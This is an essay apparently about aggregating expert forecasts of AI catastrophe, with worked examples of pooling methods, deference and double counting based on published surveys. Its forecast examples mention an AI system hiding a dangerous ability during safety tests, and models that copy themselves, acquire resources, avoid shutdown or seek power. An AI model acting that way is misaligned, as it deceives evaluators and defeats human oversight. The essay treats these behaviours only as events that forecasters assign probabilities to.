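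Suppose she gives the pessimists a weight of 0.3, a middle group 0.4 and the optimists 0.3. Given the effort condition, the three camps put the probability of success at 0.15, 0.75 and 0.98. Her credence is then 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.98, which is about 0.64.

So far this is just a linear pool, but the method differs from one once she learns something new. Suppose a leading AI system hides a dangerous ability during safety tests, and the camps had given this event probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. She multiplies each camp's weight by the probability it gave the event, then divides each result by their total, 0.40, so that the new weights add up to 1.

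| Camp | Old weight | Probability of the observation | Product | New weight | Success given effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimists | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Middle group | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Optimists | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.98 |

With the new weights her credence is 0.51. It has fallen by 13 percentage points even though no camp changed its forecast of success.

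A linear pool with fixed weights would still give 0.64. It would change only if the camps revised their forecasts, and even then it would change too little, because its weights would not reflect that the pessimists predicted the event better than the optimists did. If the middle group also lowered its forecast from 0.75 to 0.65, the fixed pool would fall to 0.60, but the mixture would fall to 0.47.

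An arithmetic mean is the right average here. It follows from the law of total probability if exactly one camp is right and each camp's weight is the chance that it is right. The logarithmic pool would give 0.75, which would make sense if the camps held separate pieces of evidence instead of rival views.

The official needs the probability each camp would give if its picture were certainly correct, but published figures may already allow for the other camp being right. For example, a pessimist who says 0.15 may be allowing for a 10% chance that the optimists are right, in which case the probability would be 0.98. Without that allowance, the pessimist's figure would be (0.15 − 0.1 × 0.98) / 0.9, or about 0.06. If the official used 0.15, she would count the optimists' view twice, once through the weight she gives them and again through the pessimist's doubts.

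She also has to decide how many camps there are. At the end of the 2023 project, the concerned group's estimates of success ranged from 45% to 97.6%, and Rosenberg and colleagues warn that their two groups contained many views. If she splits a camp in two, she should split its weight too, so that it doesn't gain influence just because she described it in more detail.

### When every camp may be wrong

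The argument for the arithmetic mean assumes that one of the camps is right, but they may all be wrong. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters both gave a low probability to AI progress that then happened. The official should therefore give some weight to the possibility that the truth is something no camp has described.

Suppose she gives the remainder a weight of 0.1 and reduces the other weights in proportion, to 0.27, 0.36 and 0.27. The three camps then contribute 0.575 to her credence. The remainder adds between 0 and 0.1, depending on how likely success is if every camp is wrong. If she guesses 0.5, her credence is about 0.63. If she would rather not guess, she can report a range from about 0.58 to 0.68.

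CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* defends ranges of this kind. It argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance, not chance, and uses the example of a die with some sides hidden. If one side certainly has a star and three others might, the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. Giving a range is more honest than guessing a single number, and the range is enough if the official would make the same decision at both ends.

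The remainder is also useful as a warning that all three camps may be wrong. Suppose the camps gave an event probabilities of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, and the official gave it 0.2 on the assumption that they were all wrong. If the event happens, the remainder's weight rises from 0.10 to 0.46. She should then stop adjusting the camps' weights and look for a new explanation.

### Estimates built from steps

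Some forecasters estimate the chance of catastrophe by listing the steps that would lead to it, estimating the probability of each step given those before it, and multiplying. The best-known example is Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on the risk of catastrophe by 2070. Its six steps include people building sufficiently capable AI, that AI being misaligned, and the AI disempowering humanity. Carlsmith's figures implied about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, which he later lowered to about 90%.

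Small changes at every step have a large effect on the result. Six steps with a probability of 0.61 each give a risk of about 5%, but six steps at 0.70 give 12%. The result also depends on whether the forecaster breaks catastrophe or success into steps. In the 2023 project, sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while one concerned participant thought that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Someone who is unsure and puts 0.5 on each of six steps will get a 98% probability of success if the steps lead to catastrophe, and 2% if they lead to success.

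With several experts, the official must also choose whether to multiply each expert's probabilities and then average the results, or to average the experts' probabilities for each step and then multiply. Suppose success requires a treaty that holds and, given the treaty, a solution to alignment.

| | Treaty holds | Alignment solved, given the treaty | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
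| Second expert | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Both experts put the probability of success at 0.09. The official also gets 0.09 if she multiplies each expert's probabilities for the steps and then averages the two results, but if she averages the experts' probabilities for each step before multiplying, she gets 0.25, nearly three times either expert's figure.

Averaging the products is right if each expert's answers follow from a single view of what will happen. For example, the first expert may believe that governments will sign only a weak treaty, which would be easy to keep but leave little time for research. If one expert is right about both steps, the probability of success is 0.09 whichever expert it is.

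Multiplying the averages makes sense if being right about treaties has nothing to do with being right about alignment. If each expert is also equally likely to be right about each step, the four combinations of their estimates give 0.09, 0.81, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.25. If the official knows that the first expert is a diplomat and the second an engineer, she can do better than either method by multiplying the diplomat's 0.9 for treaties by the engineer's 0.9 for alignment, which gives 0.81.

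The two methods differ by the covariance between the experts' answers, a measure of whether people who give high answers to one step also give high answers to the other:

average of products = product of averages + covariance

Here the covariance is −0.16. With camps it will usually be positive, because an optimist tends to be optimistic about every step. If one expert gives both steps a probability of 0.9 and the other gives both 0.1, averaging the products gives 0.41, while multiplying the averages gives 0.25. When experts form camps, the official should therefore multiply each expert's probabilities before averaging across experts, which keeps each camp's estimates together.

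This problem affects a more optimistic reading of Carlsmith's model. For a 2022 essay contest, a health economist asked 42 people who follow AI risk for a probability at each of its steps. Simple averages of their answers implied a 50% to 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe from out-of-control AI. The economist argued that such averages mislead, because one unlikely step makes the whole chain unlikely, so most combinations of plausible answers give a low risk. The economist's best estimate of the chance of avoiding catastrophe was 98.4%, with the conclusion that the chance was more likely than not above 97%.

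That conclusion could be true and still be a poor guide to the official's credence. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%. She probably lives in a low-risk world, but her credence in success should be the weighted average across both possibilities, about 95%, because the high-risk world accounts for nearly all the danger.

The result also depends on whether the calculation keeps each person's answers together. Suppose one person gives each of the two steps to catastrophe a probability of 0.9, and another gives each 0.1. Pairing every answer for the first step with every answer for the second gives risks of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. The median is a fairly reassuring 0.09, even though one of the two people thinks the risk is 0.81.

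The essay's practical advice, to spend more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, is better than its headline figure. Its respondents gave similar answers to most steps whether or not they considered themselves experts. The two groups disagreed mainly about humanity's chance of stopping a misaligned AI. The experts put it at only about one in four, while the others thought it was about even. Field's respondents disagreed about much the same thing, whether people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

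### Finding observations that separate the camps

To test such a disagreement, the official can ask each camp to give probabilities for various events in the next few years. An event is informative if the camps give it very different probabilities. Once the outcome is known, the official can multiply the odds between the camps by the ratio of the probabilities they gave that outcome, as with the tournament questions that resolve in 2030.

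The table applies this to median forecasts from Rosenberg and colleagues.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics | If it happens, odds move towards the concerned by | If not, odds move towards the sceptics by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25 | 1.3 |
| Developers disable an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 6 | 1.4 |
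| Computing needed for the best performance in a major area of AI falls a hundredfold within a month | 15% | 2% | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| US government requires testing before deployment | 80% | 10% | 8 | 4.5 |
| Governments enforce an international pause of at least six months | 5% | 3% | 1.7 | 1.02 |

The official can learn more than the participants expected to, as the first event shows. If she gives the two camps' original medians equal weight, her credence in success starts at about 0.87. If evaluators find all three abilities, the concerned group's weight rises to 0.96 and her credence falls to about 0.76. If they don't, her credence rises to about 0.90. Rosenberg and colleagues measured how much an answer would narrow the participants' disagreement. The official isn't committed to either camp, so she can also learn from which camp predicted the answer.

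But she shouldn't take a factor of 25 literally. It depends on the sceptics' median of 1%, which comes from only 11 people. Blake gave the same event 15%. If the sceptics' median had been 5%, the factor would have been 5.

The camps' forecasts must also follow from their views of AI. Their forecasts about the law on testing may not, because the median participant in each group said that such a law wouldn't change their estimate of the risk at all. The groups may simply have disagreed about American politics. In that case, although the outcome would shift the odds substantially either way, it would only show which group understands Congress better. The official should ask each camp to explain its forecast, and ignore the event if the explanation doesn't mention how AI systems behave or how well people can control them.

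Questions about what other people will think have a similar weakness. For each group, the most informative question with an answer by 2030 was whether people it trusted would change their minds, with the sceptics looking to superforecasters and the concerned group to leading alignment researchers. But those people might change their minds because of persuasion or fashion rather than new evidence, so the official would do better to ask what evidence would change their minds and watch for it.

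As with the four AI results in the 2022 tournament, she should not treat related events as independent. If evaluators find all three abilities and developers also disable a power-seeking system, multiplying the factors of 25 and 6 would move the odds by a factor of 150, which is probably far too much. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask about combinations of events, so she can't get the right number from their figures, but she could get it by asking each camp how likely the second event would be if the first had already happened.

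## Adding one's own judgement without counting anyone twice

Once the official has combined the experts' views, she has to decide what to do with her own. Suppose she has read the main arguments and her independent impression is that success has a probability of 0.60, while the experts' pooled figure is 0.80. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) describes the possible responses by how much weight a person gives herself. The table uses illustrative weights and a linear pool.

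| Position | Weight on her own impression | Final credence |
|---|---|---|
| Steadfast: she stays close to her own reading of the evidence | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Equal weight: she treats her view and the pooled view alike | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Deferential: she adopts almost exactly what others think | 0.05 | 0.79 |

### Meeting halfway or standing firm

The philosophers Adam Elga and David Christensen defend conciliatory views, according to which a person should move substantially towards the opinion of someone she regards as an equal. *Epistemic modesty* (2017) describes the simplest case, in which you meet someone exactly as intelligent, rational and well-informed as you are, who also shares your basic assumptions. In a standard example, two such people watch the same horse race, and one is confident that Horse A won while the other is just as confident that Horse B did. It seems clear that both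 should become much less sure.

Elga argued that favouring one's own verdict has an absurd result. Suppose the two friends disagree about ten close finishes and never learn the official results. If each could favour her own verdict every time, each could conclude that she was right about most of the races and must have better eyesight. Neither would have any evidence for this except her own disputed verdicts.

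Defenders of the steadfast view, who include Kelly according to Easwaran and colleagues, reply that a disagreement doesn't change what the original evidence supports. If one person has read the evidence correctly and the other has made a mistake, they are not in the same position, and it would be strange for the first to give up half of a well-founded belief. The weakness of this reply is that both people feel as if they are the one who read the evidence correctly. The official can use it only if she has some sign, apart from her own confidence, that the mistake isn't hers, such as knowing that the experts hadn't seen a report she had read.

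Giving equals equal weight is also less precise than it sounds. Jehle and Fitelson (2009) complained that its defenders had never given an exact rule for changing one's credence. Most people take it to mean averaging, but someone who averages after each meeting gets different answers depending on whom she meets first. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of a person with a credence of 0.3 who meets one equal at 0.5 and another at 0.8. She ends at 0.6 if she meets them in that order and at 0.525 if she meets them in the opposite order. If she averages all three figures at once, she gets 0.533. The official should therefore collect every estimate before averaging any of them.

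### Near-total deference

Giving everyone equal weight comes close to complete deference when a person has many equals. If she has nine, her own opinion gets a weight of only 0.1. Lewis (2017) goes further in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, arguing that in virtually all cases a person's credence should be dominated by the credences of her equals and superiors, and that she should pay almost no attention to the view she finds most persuasive.

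One of his arguments, from symmetry, is that an opinion being mine is no reason to think it more accurate. He also compares opinions to repeated measurements. Nobody with ten readings from equally good thermometers would use only the one she took herself. The same reasoning explains why the average of a crowd's guesses is often more accurate than most of the individual guesses.

The strength of these arguments depends on how many independent measurements there are. In the earlier example of setting weights, a panel of forecasters, a community of safety researchers and a lone engineer had scores of 3.1, 3.0 and 0.5 after allowing for shared errors and quality. An official who worked independently and had a quality factor of 0.5 would raise the total from 6.6 to 7.1. Her weight would be 0.5/7.1, or about 0.07, even though 91 other people contributed. If she learned most of her arguments from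 those people, she shares their errors and should get less weight.

A reader of *In defence of epistemic modesty distillation*, a shortened version of Lewis's essay, asked what a modest person should do if the experts on knowledge reject strong modesty. That person could not consistently defer to them and remain strongly modest. But philosophers who study disagreement are divided, so deferring to them would probably lead to a more moderate policy. This is awkward for Lewis's thesis, but it doesn't give the official a reason to ignore experts on AI.

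Yudkowsky made a more practical case against modesty in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He thought a consensus deserves trust only where people have a reason to get the answer right and the power to act on it. Investors can make money by trading on predictable errors in share prices, so an amateur shouldn't expect to find any. Central bankers don't get rich by choosing better policies, so Yudkowsky thought it reasonable to side with economists who believed the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, even though the bank's own experts disagreed.

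Nobody will get rich by correctly forecasting an AI catastrophe, so by Yudkowsky's test the experts' pooled figure could easily be wrong. That gives the official a reason to trust the experts less but not to trust herself more, since she isn't rewarded for accuracy either. In his central banking example, Yudkowsky also relied on other economists, so he was choosing between experts and not only consulting his own intuition. Lewis uses day trading as a warning against relying on one's own intuitions, which fits this reading because Yudkowsky also expects amateurs to lose in that market.

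The official can accept part of both arguments. Her general sense of whether AI will go well deserves a weight close to Lewis's. Specific knowledge that the experts lack may deserve much more. For example, if she has spent years enforcing arms treaties, she could be better than most machine-learning researchers at judging whether inspectors would catch a hidden data centre. She should use that judgement to adjust that part of the forecast and leave the rest to the experts.

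### When agreement should raise confidence

So far the official's final credence has always fallen between her own figure and the experts'. Christensen described a case in which it shouldn't. A doctor works out a drug dose and is 97% confident that it is right. She asks an equally qualified colleague to work it out independently, and the colleague arrives at the same dose with 96% confidence. This agreement should make the first doctor more confident, but averaging the two figures would lower her confidence to 96.5%.

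Easwaran and colleagues propose multiplying the two people's odds. The doctors' odds are about 32 to 1 and 24 to 1, so the product is nearly 780 to 1, or a probability of about 0.9987. Under this rule, two friends who each think it 60% likely that Montevideo is the capital of Uruguay should both move to 69%. They call this effect synergy. The rule still treats the two people equally, because swapping their opinions doesn't change the answer. The order in which a person hears from several others doesn't change it either.

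The rule multiplies the official's odds of 1.5 (a probability of 0.60) by the experts' odds of 4 (0.80), which gives odds of 6, or a probability of 0.86. This is higher than either starting probability. Although her figure is lower than the experts', under the rule's assumptions it is further evidence for success because it is above 50%.

Those assumptions are that both sides started at 50% and then gathered separate evidence. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains why the rule works under them. If the opinions concern an objective chance, multiplying adds the other person's evidence to one's own. In the earlier example of two people who each watched a biased coin land 100 times, multiplying their probabilities for each possible bias gives exactly what someone would believe after seeing all 200 tosses, if they all started out thinking every bias equally likely.

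The official and the experts have mostly read the same arguments. Suppose that anyone who knew only this shared material would put the chance of success at 0.70, or odds of 2.33. She should then divide the product, 6, by those odds, as in the earlier formula for two researchers with the same starting point. This gives odds of about 2.6, or a probability of 0.72. Her private evidence now counts against success, because it lowered her from 0.70 to 0.60. The same two figures can therefore give 0.86 or 0.72, depending on what the two sides had in common. Since the official can seldom estimate this, she should go above the experts' figure only when she can name the separate evidence that justifies it.

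### Estimates that already include other people's

Dividing out shared evidence is possible only if people say what they share, and published estimates of AI risk rarely do. Many of them also include deference. Suppose a researcher reports 0.80, having given half the weight, in log odds, to a community figure of 0.70. If d is the weight she gave to the community, her own impression was

ln odds(impression) = [ln odds(reported) − d × ln odds(community)] / (1 − d)

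The log odds of 0.80 and 0.70 are 1.39 and 0.85. With d = 0.5, her impression had log odds of (1.39 − 0.42)/0.5, or about 1.93, which is a probability of 0.87.

If the official missed this and pooled the reported 0.80 equally with the community's 0.70, again in log odds, she would get 0.75. That would give the researcher's own thinking a quarter of the weight and the community's view three quarters. If she pooled the researcher's own 0.87 with the 0.70 instead, she would get 0.80, with the equal weights she intended.

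The correction becomes unreliable when people defer heavily, because dividing by a small number magnifies any mistake. The table shows the impression behind a reported 0.80 for two possible community figures.

| Weight given to the community | Community at 0.70 | Community at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.998 | 0.98 |

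In the last row, the researcher's remaining risk is 0.2% or 2%, depending on whether the community's figure was 0.70 or 0.75. Someone who defers this much has given the official almost no usable information about her own view, so it is better to count her community once and not count her separately.

The official must also avoid correcting twice for people copying one another. When she assumes that a group's errors are highly correlated, she already gives the group less weight to account for this. If she then recovers the members' separate impressions, she should also assume a lower correlation.

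She can also count her own judgement twice. If she divided the experts into camps and gave the pessimists a weight of 0.3 partly because she found their arguments weak, the mixture already includes her judgement, and averaging it with her own 0.60 would use that judgement again. She should either set the camp weights without considering her own opinion of the conclusion, or let that opinion influence the weights and not average in her 0.60.

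### Hinton's two figures

Hinton has given both kinds of estimate. In a recorded question-and-answer session in 2024, he said he thought the existential risk was more than 50%, but that he didn't say so because other people thought it was lower. He considered 10 to 20% plausible once he took into account the opinions of everyone he knew. His independent impression of the chance of success was therefore below 0.5, and his all-things-considered credence was between 0.8 and 0.9.

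Others tend to quote only one of Hinton's two figures. QUT's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, an article from an Australian university, says he gives a 10–20% chance of human extinction within three decades. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes him as saying "more than 50 percent". A reader who saw only one of these pages could badly misjudge either his view of the arguments or what he would bet on.

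Judging by his figures, he seems to have given his own view little weight. Suppose his colleagues' pooled figure was 0.90 and his own impression was 0.5, the highest value consistent with what he said. To get 0.85 by averaging log odds, he would have had to give his own impression a weight of about 0.2. If his impression was lower than 0.5, the weight was smaller. An official who is already pooling the views of other AI researchers should use his impression rather than the 0.85, which mostly reflects their views.

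Deference also adds a source of error, because people can defer only to what they believe others think. In the same session, Hinton put Yudkowsky's confidence in the danger at 99.999%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* corrects Hinton and calls that degree of confidence insane.

### How deference spreads

A community whose members adjust towards one another can come to agree without learning anything. Suppose four researchers have impressions of 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.30, and each year they all move halfway, in log odds, towards the group's logarithmic pool.

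| | A | B | C | D | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| After one year | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| After three years | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The pool hasn't changed, but the gap between the highest and lowest figures has shrunk from 65 percentage points to 9. A newcomer might conclude from the narrow range that the researchers have settled the question. She also couldn't tell that one of them had found the arguments for catastrophe convincing.

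Multiplying odds makes the problem worse. Easwaran and colleagues consider someone with a probability of 0.8 who hears from two peers at 0.6. If their evidence is independent, she should move to 0.90. But if the two have already talked and both moved to 0.69, multiplying her odds by theirs takes her to 0.95, as if she had met four people at 0.6.

The order in which people speak can matter even more. A comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes a crowd whose members guess a cow's weight one after another. Each guess is a weighted average of what the person sees and the average of the earlier guesses:

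guess = D × (crowd average) + (1 − D) × (direct observation)

In the commenter's unpublished simulations, the crowd approached the true weight more slowly as D increased. The formula gives the size of this effect for 100 people whose observations are independent and equally accurate, if the first person has nobody to defer to.

| Deference (D) | First person's share of the final average | Independent guesses that would be as accurate |
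|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 42 |
| 0.9 | 66% | 2.3 |

With 90% deference, the average of a hundred people's estimates contains little more information than the average of two people's. Each person may still have been sensible to defer, since the crowd's average is often better than one person's quick guess. But people who consult the average later get less new information from it. This is the best objection to Lewis's policy as a rule for what people say in public, though it doesn't refute the policy as a rule for what they should privately believe.

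When people announce their conclusions one after another, the later announcements can stop adding information. Suppose each person receives a private clue that is right two thirds of the time, and says in turn whether she thinks a claim is true. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced goes with her own clue. If the first two people say yes, the third should also say yes even if her clue points to no, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so their announcements reveal nothing about their own clues. The first two clues are both wrong one time in nine, and then everyone reaches the wrong conclusion. Economists call this an information cascade, and in 1998 Anderson and Holt reported producing such cascades in a laboratory. The cascade would stop if people announced their clues instead of their conclusions.

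A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* described something similar from 2018. More than a dozen people told him that AI would soon pass a certain threshold, mostly because people they trusted had said so. He questioned a couple of those people and found that they had heard it from others, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. About a year later, Hassabis turned out to be right. The dozen people had chosen a good source, but anyone who counted their views as a dozen separate forecasts would have been just as confident if he had been wrong.

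### Discounts that reward exaggeration

Some people deliberately move their estimates only part of the way towards those of worried experts. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere (2023) explained why he distrusted very high risk estimates, such as an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He thought people were more likely to find and spread arguments for danger than arguments against it, that the community had unhealthy ways of forming beliefs, and that long chains of reasoning with imperfect concepts should leave everyone less certain.

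One reader replied that he already allowed for such worries by deferring "at a discount". He found the worried experts' arguments fairly persuasive, so he started from a middling estimate of the risk and then lowered it to about 5%, which means a 95% chance of success. But he pointed out that if the experts knew people like him would discount their figures, they would have a reason to give more extreme ones.

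Suppose a pessimist believes the chance of success is 0.30, and the official halves the log odds of every alarming estimate. If the pessimist reports honestly, the official arrives at 0.40. To bring the official to 0.30, the pessimist would have to report 0.16. If the official noticed this and began to quarter the log odds, the pessimist would have to report 0.03 to get the same result. An honest pessimist who reported 0.30 would then move the official only to 0.45.

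Another commenter agreed that the incentive could exist but saw no sign that anyone was acting on it, and nobody in the exchange produced evidence of deliberate exaggeration. The official can still weaken the incentive. She should base any discount on how a person's past forecasts turned out, and apply the same standard to optimists. It also helps to ask for forecasts of events in the next year or two, because everyone will soon see if those were exaggerated.

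Discounts, like opinions, can be counted twice. The reader who deferred at a discount thought that Sempere's worries had few implications for people who already put the risk near 5%, since many of them had applied the same discount. If the official raised such a person's 0.95 chance of avoiding catastrophe to correct for the community's biases, she would correct for them twice. She should ask what adjustments the person has already made, though the answer may not be very systematic. A third commenter suspected that many people say 5% simply because they can't rule catastrophe out, and asked why they had chosen 1 in 20 and not 1 in 1,000.

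### Why form an opinion at all

The official may wonder whether forming her own view is worth the effort if it will receive a weight of only 0.07. In 2026 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum described a similar doubt about forecasting when powerful AI will arrive. The contributor thought Kokotajlo and other forecasters were smarter and better informed and had spent thousands more hours on the question, so the chance of improving on their forecasts seemed tiny. Half joking, the contributor considered assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around the chosen forecaster's view.

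The contributor came to think this was a mistake, for reasons that had little to do with forecasting better than the experts. Someone who has only copied a number can't tell how to change it when something new happens. Choosing whom to copy also takes judgement, such as whether to favour the good calibration of superforecasters or the inside information of the heads of AI companies. People who want to do useful work on AI need to understand the reasons behind the forecasts. Surveys also become less informative when respondents have only copied one another.

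These are good reasons, but one can accept them and still give one's own impression very little weight. The official can study the question to notice which observations matter, and still base her budget mostly on the experts' figure. Even someone who doesn't want to think about the question herself should average the experts' forecasts rather than pick one at random, because the average (the linear pool) has a better expected quadratic score than a random pick, whatever happens.

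### Reporting the result

Sam Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests that people say whose views they are adopting and how they arrived at their own. Its sample answers include one from someone who spent half an hour putting her own numbers into a published model but hasn't checked its assumptions, one from someone who defers to the researcher who seems to have thought about the question most, and one from someone who has no independent view and doesn't know whom to trust. Clarke thought the same practice would help with estimates of catastrophe.

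Keeping impressions separate from final beliefs takes some discipline, since one commenter found that they "bleed into each other" over time. Writing down the impression before looking at anyone else's number makes this less likely. A comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty* also distinguishes a person's first reaction to the arguments from her view after allowing for errors in her own reasoning. If the official's first reaction is 0.50, but she moves to 0.60 because her model of AI may be wrong, then 0.60 is the impression to report, because it includes her doubts about her own reasoning but nobody else's opinion.

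The official's report needs only four entries. Anyone who later pools her view with other people's should use the first entry, not the last.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Impression | 0.60, from reading the main arguments on both sides, before seeing any estimates |
| Pooled view | 0.80, a linear pool of forecasters, safety researchers and one engineer, without my own figure and corrected where people said how far they had deferred |
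| Weight on my impression | 0.07, because I worked independently but have no special expertise |
| Final credence | 0.07 × 0.60 + 0.93 × 0.80 = 0.79 |

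## A complete calculation from published figures

The official can now run the whole procedure on three published medians. Stated as chances of success, they are 0.90 for AI researchers in December 2024, 0.75 for the leaders on existential risk in February 2026, and about 0.996 for the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. None of the three groups answered exactly her question, which is whether humanity will avoid both extinction and permanent disempowerment by AI until 2100, given a stated effort.

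### Making the figures comparable

The researchers considered AI alone but set no end date, so their 0.90 includes risks after 2100 and is probably a little too low for the official's purpose. The size of the error is hard to guess, because the period can matter a great deal. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, LEAP, the median expert who assumes rapid AI progress puts the chance of avoiding a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity at 99% until 2030, 95% until 2050 and 90% until 2100, so half of the risk up to 2100 falls after 2050. The researchers didn't say when they expected a catastrophe, so the official doesn't adjust their figure.

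The leaders' figure of 0.75 is also too low, because it covers catastrophes from any cause, not just AI. LEAP's median expert attributes about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. If two thirds of the leaders' 25% risk came from AI, their chance of success would be 0.83. But many of these leaders work on AI and may attribute more of the risk to it, so the official keeps 0.75 and tests 0.83 later.

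The superforecasters' 0.996 needs the largest correction, because it covers only extinction and predates ChatGPT. At Greenblatt's ratio of one extinction to every four AI takeovers, a 0.38% risk of extinction implies a 1.5% risk of takeover, or a 0.985 chance of success. The same superforecasters gave about 0.98 for avoiding an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and so did LEAP's median expert in 2026, assuming slow progress. These outcomes don't exactly match hers, but 0.98 is a better sceptical figure than 0.996. Repeating the calculation with LEAP's 0.90 for rapid progress would show how much the result depends on this figure.

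### Pooling the groups

The official has no strong reason to trust one group more than another, so she gives each a weight of one third.

| Figure used for the third group | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.996, superforecasters on extinction | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 0.98, the corrected figure | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 0.90, LEAP experts assuming rapid progress | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| No third group | 0.825 | 0.84 |

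Correcting the third figure from 0.996 to 0.98 lowers the linear pool by half a percentage point and the logarithmic pool by more than three. The official has only a few figures and can't verify the most confident one, so she uses the linear pool, 0.88, and keeps the logarithmic pool for comparison.

She could also use each group's mean answer instead of its median. The means are 0.82 for the researchers and 0.66 for the leaders. She has no comparable mean for the sceptics, so she keeps 0.98 for them. The linear pool then falls to 0.82 and the logarithmic pool to 0.88. Without the sceptics, the linear pool falls to 0.74 and the logarithmic pool to 0.75.

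A very worried minority in each group raises the mean risk. Nine of the 59 leaders put the risk at 70% or more, which contributes at least 10.7 percentage points of the group's 34% mean. Among the researchers, 26% put the risk at 25% or more, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

There is a good argument for using means. The mean of a group's answers is a linear pool of its members' views, so an official who trusts linear pooling to combine the groups needs a reason not to use it within each group. Her reason is the risk of careless answers, which is more serious among 1,580 researchers than among 59 people who think about existential risk for a living. She uses medians for both groups and records how much using means would change the result.

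### Adding the effort

So far she has a chance of success as things will actually go. To get the chance given enough effort, she needs P(E), the probability that the effort happens, and the gain, meaning the difference between the chance of success with the effort and without it. From the law of total probability,

P(success | E) = P(success) + (1 − P(E)) × gain

She chooses P(E) = 0.5. That would be far too high for a treaty like Plan A, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors gave a 5–20% chance, so she has a more modest effort in mind. For comparison, LEAP's median expert and median superforecaster both give a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

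She tries 0.06 for the gain. This is a guess, but it lies between Christiano's old estimate of about 5 points from thorough preparation and the 9-point fall in the mean when the 2021 survey asked about a world without further work by longtermists. She also assumes that the effort is no more likely in a dangerous world than in a safe one, so she can treat the gain as caused by the effort.

Half of 0.06 is 0.03, so the linear pool rises from 0.88 to 0.91. With the superforecasters' uncorrected estimates, the logarithmic pool rises from 0.95 to 0.98. If she had guessed a gain of 0.10, the logarithmic pool would have risen to 0.9505 + 0.05 = 1.0005, which is impossible because a probability cannot be greater than 1. The gain cannot exceed P(failure) / (1 − P(E)), so someone who thinks success is already very likely must also think that effort can add little.

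Even the gain of 0.06 fails this test for the sceptics taken alone, since 0.98 + 0.03 is 1.01. The linear pool hid the problem by averaging their figure with lower ones. The official can avoid it by assuming that effort multiplies each group's odds of success by the same factor, because multiplying odds never produces a probability above 1. She chooses a factor of 2. If o is a group's odds without the effort, she looks for the o that satisfies

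P(success) = ½ × o/(1 + o) + ½ × 2o/(1 + 2o)

For the researchers, o is about 6.7. Their chance of success is then 0.87 without the effort and 0.93 with it. The average of the two is 0.90, as it should be.

| | As things stand | Without the effort | With the effort | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Leaders on existential risk | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
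| Sceptical forecasters | 0.98 | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.013 |
| Linear pool | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.07 |

The pooled answer is still 0.91, but now every group's figures are possible. Doubling the odds is as much a guess as adding 0.06, and it assumes that the three groups agree on the factor, which they may not. Kokotajlo's 85% with Plan A and the illustrative 40% without it imply that the plan multiplies the odds by 8.5, while a sceptic who thinks AI is harmless might put the factor at 1.

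### How far each choice moves the answer

Last, the official mixes in her own impression, which she takes to be 0.60 given the effort, with the weight of 0.07 from the earlier example. The final credence is 0.93 × 0.91 + 0.07 × 0.60, or about 0.89.

To see which choices matter, she changes one at a time and reruns the calculation. Two of the tests bring in new people. The first uses a forecast by thirteen members of Samotsvety, a small team of successful forecasters, which put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, barring an earlier catastrophe. One argument for preferring them to the tournament's superforecasters is that they probably thought about AI for longer and knew more about the technology. But the tournament had more participants and paid them for good forecasts, including forecasts of what other people would say. The second test adds the audience at Harvard, whose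 median was about 50% in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

| Choice | Change | Final credence |
|---|---|---|
| None | The calculation above | 0.89 |
| Who is included | Leave out the sceptics | 0.85 |
| | Leave out the leaders | 0.93 |
| | Replace the sceptics with Samotsvety | 0.83 |
| | Add the Harvard audience as a fourth group | 0.81 |
| What the leaders meant | Two thirds of their risk comes from AI | 0.91 |
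| Formula | Logarithmic pool of the groups | 0.92 |
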